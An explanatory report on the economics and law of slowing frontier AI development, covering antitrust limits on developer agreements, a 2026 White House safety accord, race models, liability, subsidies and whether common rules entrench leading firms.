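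A concern for safety doesn't by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court replied that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, nevertheless argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful because they increase output and promote competition.

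Companies can already share much safety information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the American authorities that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if the sharing was properly designed. The same reasoning could cover warnings about model flaws, incidents and methods of defence. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are legally riskier. Any developer may slow down on its own, and a company planning joint work can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object.

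The department's answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination on the pace of AI.

European law is no more lenient toward agreements to slow development. The ban on anticompetitive agreements in Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly covers those that limit production, technical development or investment. An agreement is exempt if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. The carmakers could lawfully have agreed on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, for example, but not on how little of the fluid to use. AI developers would have to show that preventing a catastrophe required them to slow down together, which is hard to prove before one has happened.

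Dario Amodei has asked the American government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added this proposal to the annual defence bill. The proposal would protect companies' warnings to each other, many of which are probably lawful already, but not an agreement to slow down. OpenAI said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. Whether a joint slowdown needed special protection was still an open question on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to contributors.

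Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by lobbying together for a rule that would restrict them all, as the potters did. American law generally allows competitors to do this, and obeying the rule requires no private agreement.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it.

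Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September and proposed three steps. First, companies would admit independent evaluators, which each company could do without consulting its rivals. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For instance, a model that could break into software by itself at a certain rate might have to pass set safety checks before its developer developed it further. The limits could also cover computing power, the kinds of training companies may run, and the use of AI to improve AI. Third, undemocratic countries would be brought in, with international inspections.

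Only the second and third steps would create a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closest to the first step. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method.

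In October 2026 Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says contains many of the Accord's principles, including risk management and outside evaluation. Making those principles compulsory would bind careless developers, but it wouldn't by itself limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, which would limit speed directly.

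### Why audits leave the race in place

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race. A safety audit doesn't change the number of developers, the size of the prize or how decisive a lead is, so each developer still requires the same reduction in danger to accept a month's delay.

If audits led every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, AI would be safer at any given speed. Another month's delay would then prevent less harm, but the reward for finishing early would stay the same. Developers in Gan's model respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

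Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced 25% more safety knowledge and the developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the developers would speed up, bringing it back to 66%.

Fudenberg and Koh expect evaluators to help because they could tell rivals sooner when a developer speeds up, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little from them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that verification slows a race during development but can make its final stage less stable.

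### Changing the market

A government could also try to change the market so that developers have less reason to race. The table compares several remedies in Gan's main case.

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and three developers race | 75% |
| One developer almost stops capability research | 57% |
| Every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 54% |
| Two developers race instead of three | 53% |
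| A common rule delays the finish by up to 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 6% |
| Every developer publishes its findings at once | 6% |

In Gan's lower case, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the unlimited common rule would reduce it to about 4%.

Merging three developers into two would still leave a race, while merging all three would end it. By Gan's formula, the remaining company would then go as slowly as under a common rule. But everyone would then depend on one company, and a foreign rival could restart the race. A merger is also harder to undo than a rule that turns out to be too strict. Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, suggests limiting the number of competitors and also supporting those that remain.

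Changing the price of computing power has less predictable effects. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers who divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, raising the price makes them safer only if using more computing power increases performance faster than safety. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Smaller differences between developers matter too: subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often makes things worse. A government would therefore need to know how much the developers differ.

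A government could instead fund a cautious developer of its own. The Harris School of Public Policy says that a public project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to advanced AI and encourage private rivals to take more care. It also says that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model. But a project far behind the frontier would probably have little influence on the leading developers, and a government worried about foreign rivals might abandon its caution.

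Making developers pay for harm would change their incentives without changing how many developers there are. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist's choice matches society's interest when the monopolist pays the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. Suppose a safe product would bring its developer £40 million in profit and its customers £60 million in benefits, and an unsafe one would do £500 million of damage. The developer would receive 40% of the benefit, so it should pay 40% of the damage, or £200 million. It would then release the product if the chance that it was unsafe was below about 17%, which is also when society would gain. If it had to pay the full £500 million, it would hold the product back if that chance was above about 7%.

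With two developers, liability can bring their joint interest into line with society's, but each may still release too early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues think governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of releasing first, so they may have to regulate releases directly. Liability is also limited because no developer could pay for the damage from a true catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption* argues that well-designed liability for survivable accidents would still discourage releases that risk catastrophe, because the same alignment failures could cause both.

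In Gan's model, full publication works as well as a common rule, and nobody has to set a speed. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so going faster wouldn't improve any developer's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI, so each would take account of all the danger its research added. In practice, developers would publish late or withhold some findings, which would restore part of the race. Foreign rivals and criminals could also use whatever developers published, and the model leaves out criminals.

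### Whether common rules protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, is suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He says these companies want barriers to entry that would protect their position (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

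Bueno de Mesquita replies that a firm may want common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm could want them for both reasons, so its motives don't show whether a rule is good. Comparing how much the rule would burden different firms is more useful. An audit costing £20 million a year would take 0.03% of a developer's revenue if it earned £60 billion a year, but 10% if it earned £200 million. A speed limit on only the most capable models wouldn't restrict the smaller developer until it came close to the frontier, and would give it time to catch up. Even that limit would protect the leaders somewhat, since a newcomer that reached the frontier couldn't overtake them by going faster.

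Ferguson is most suspicious of regulation that comes with an exemption, and a common rule doesn't need one if the government sets it. Having the government set the rule would also answer much of Gomez's objection, although officials would still depend on the largest developers for much of what they know about the technology.
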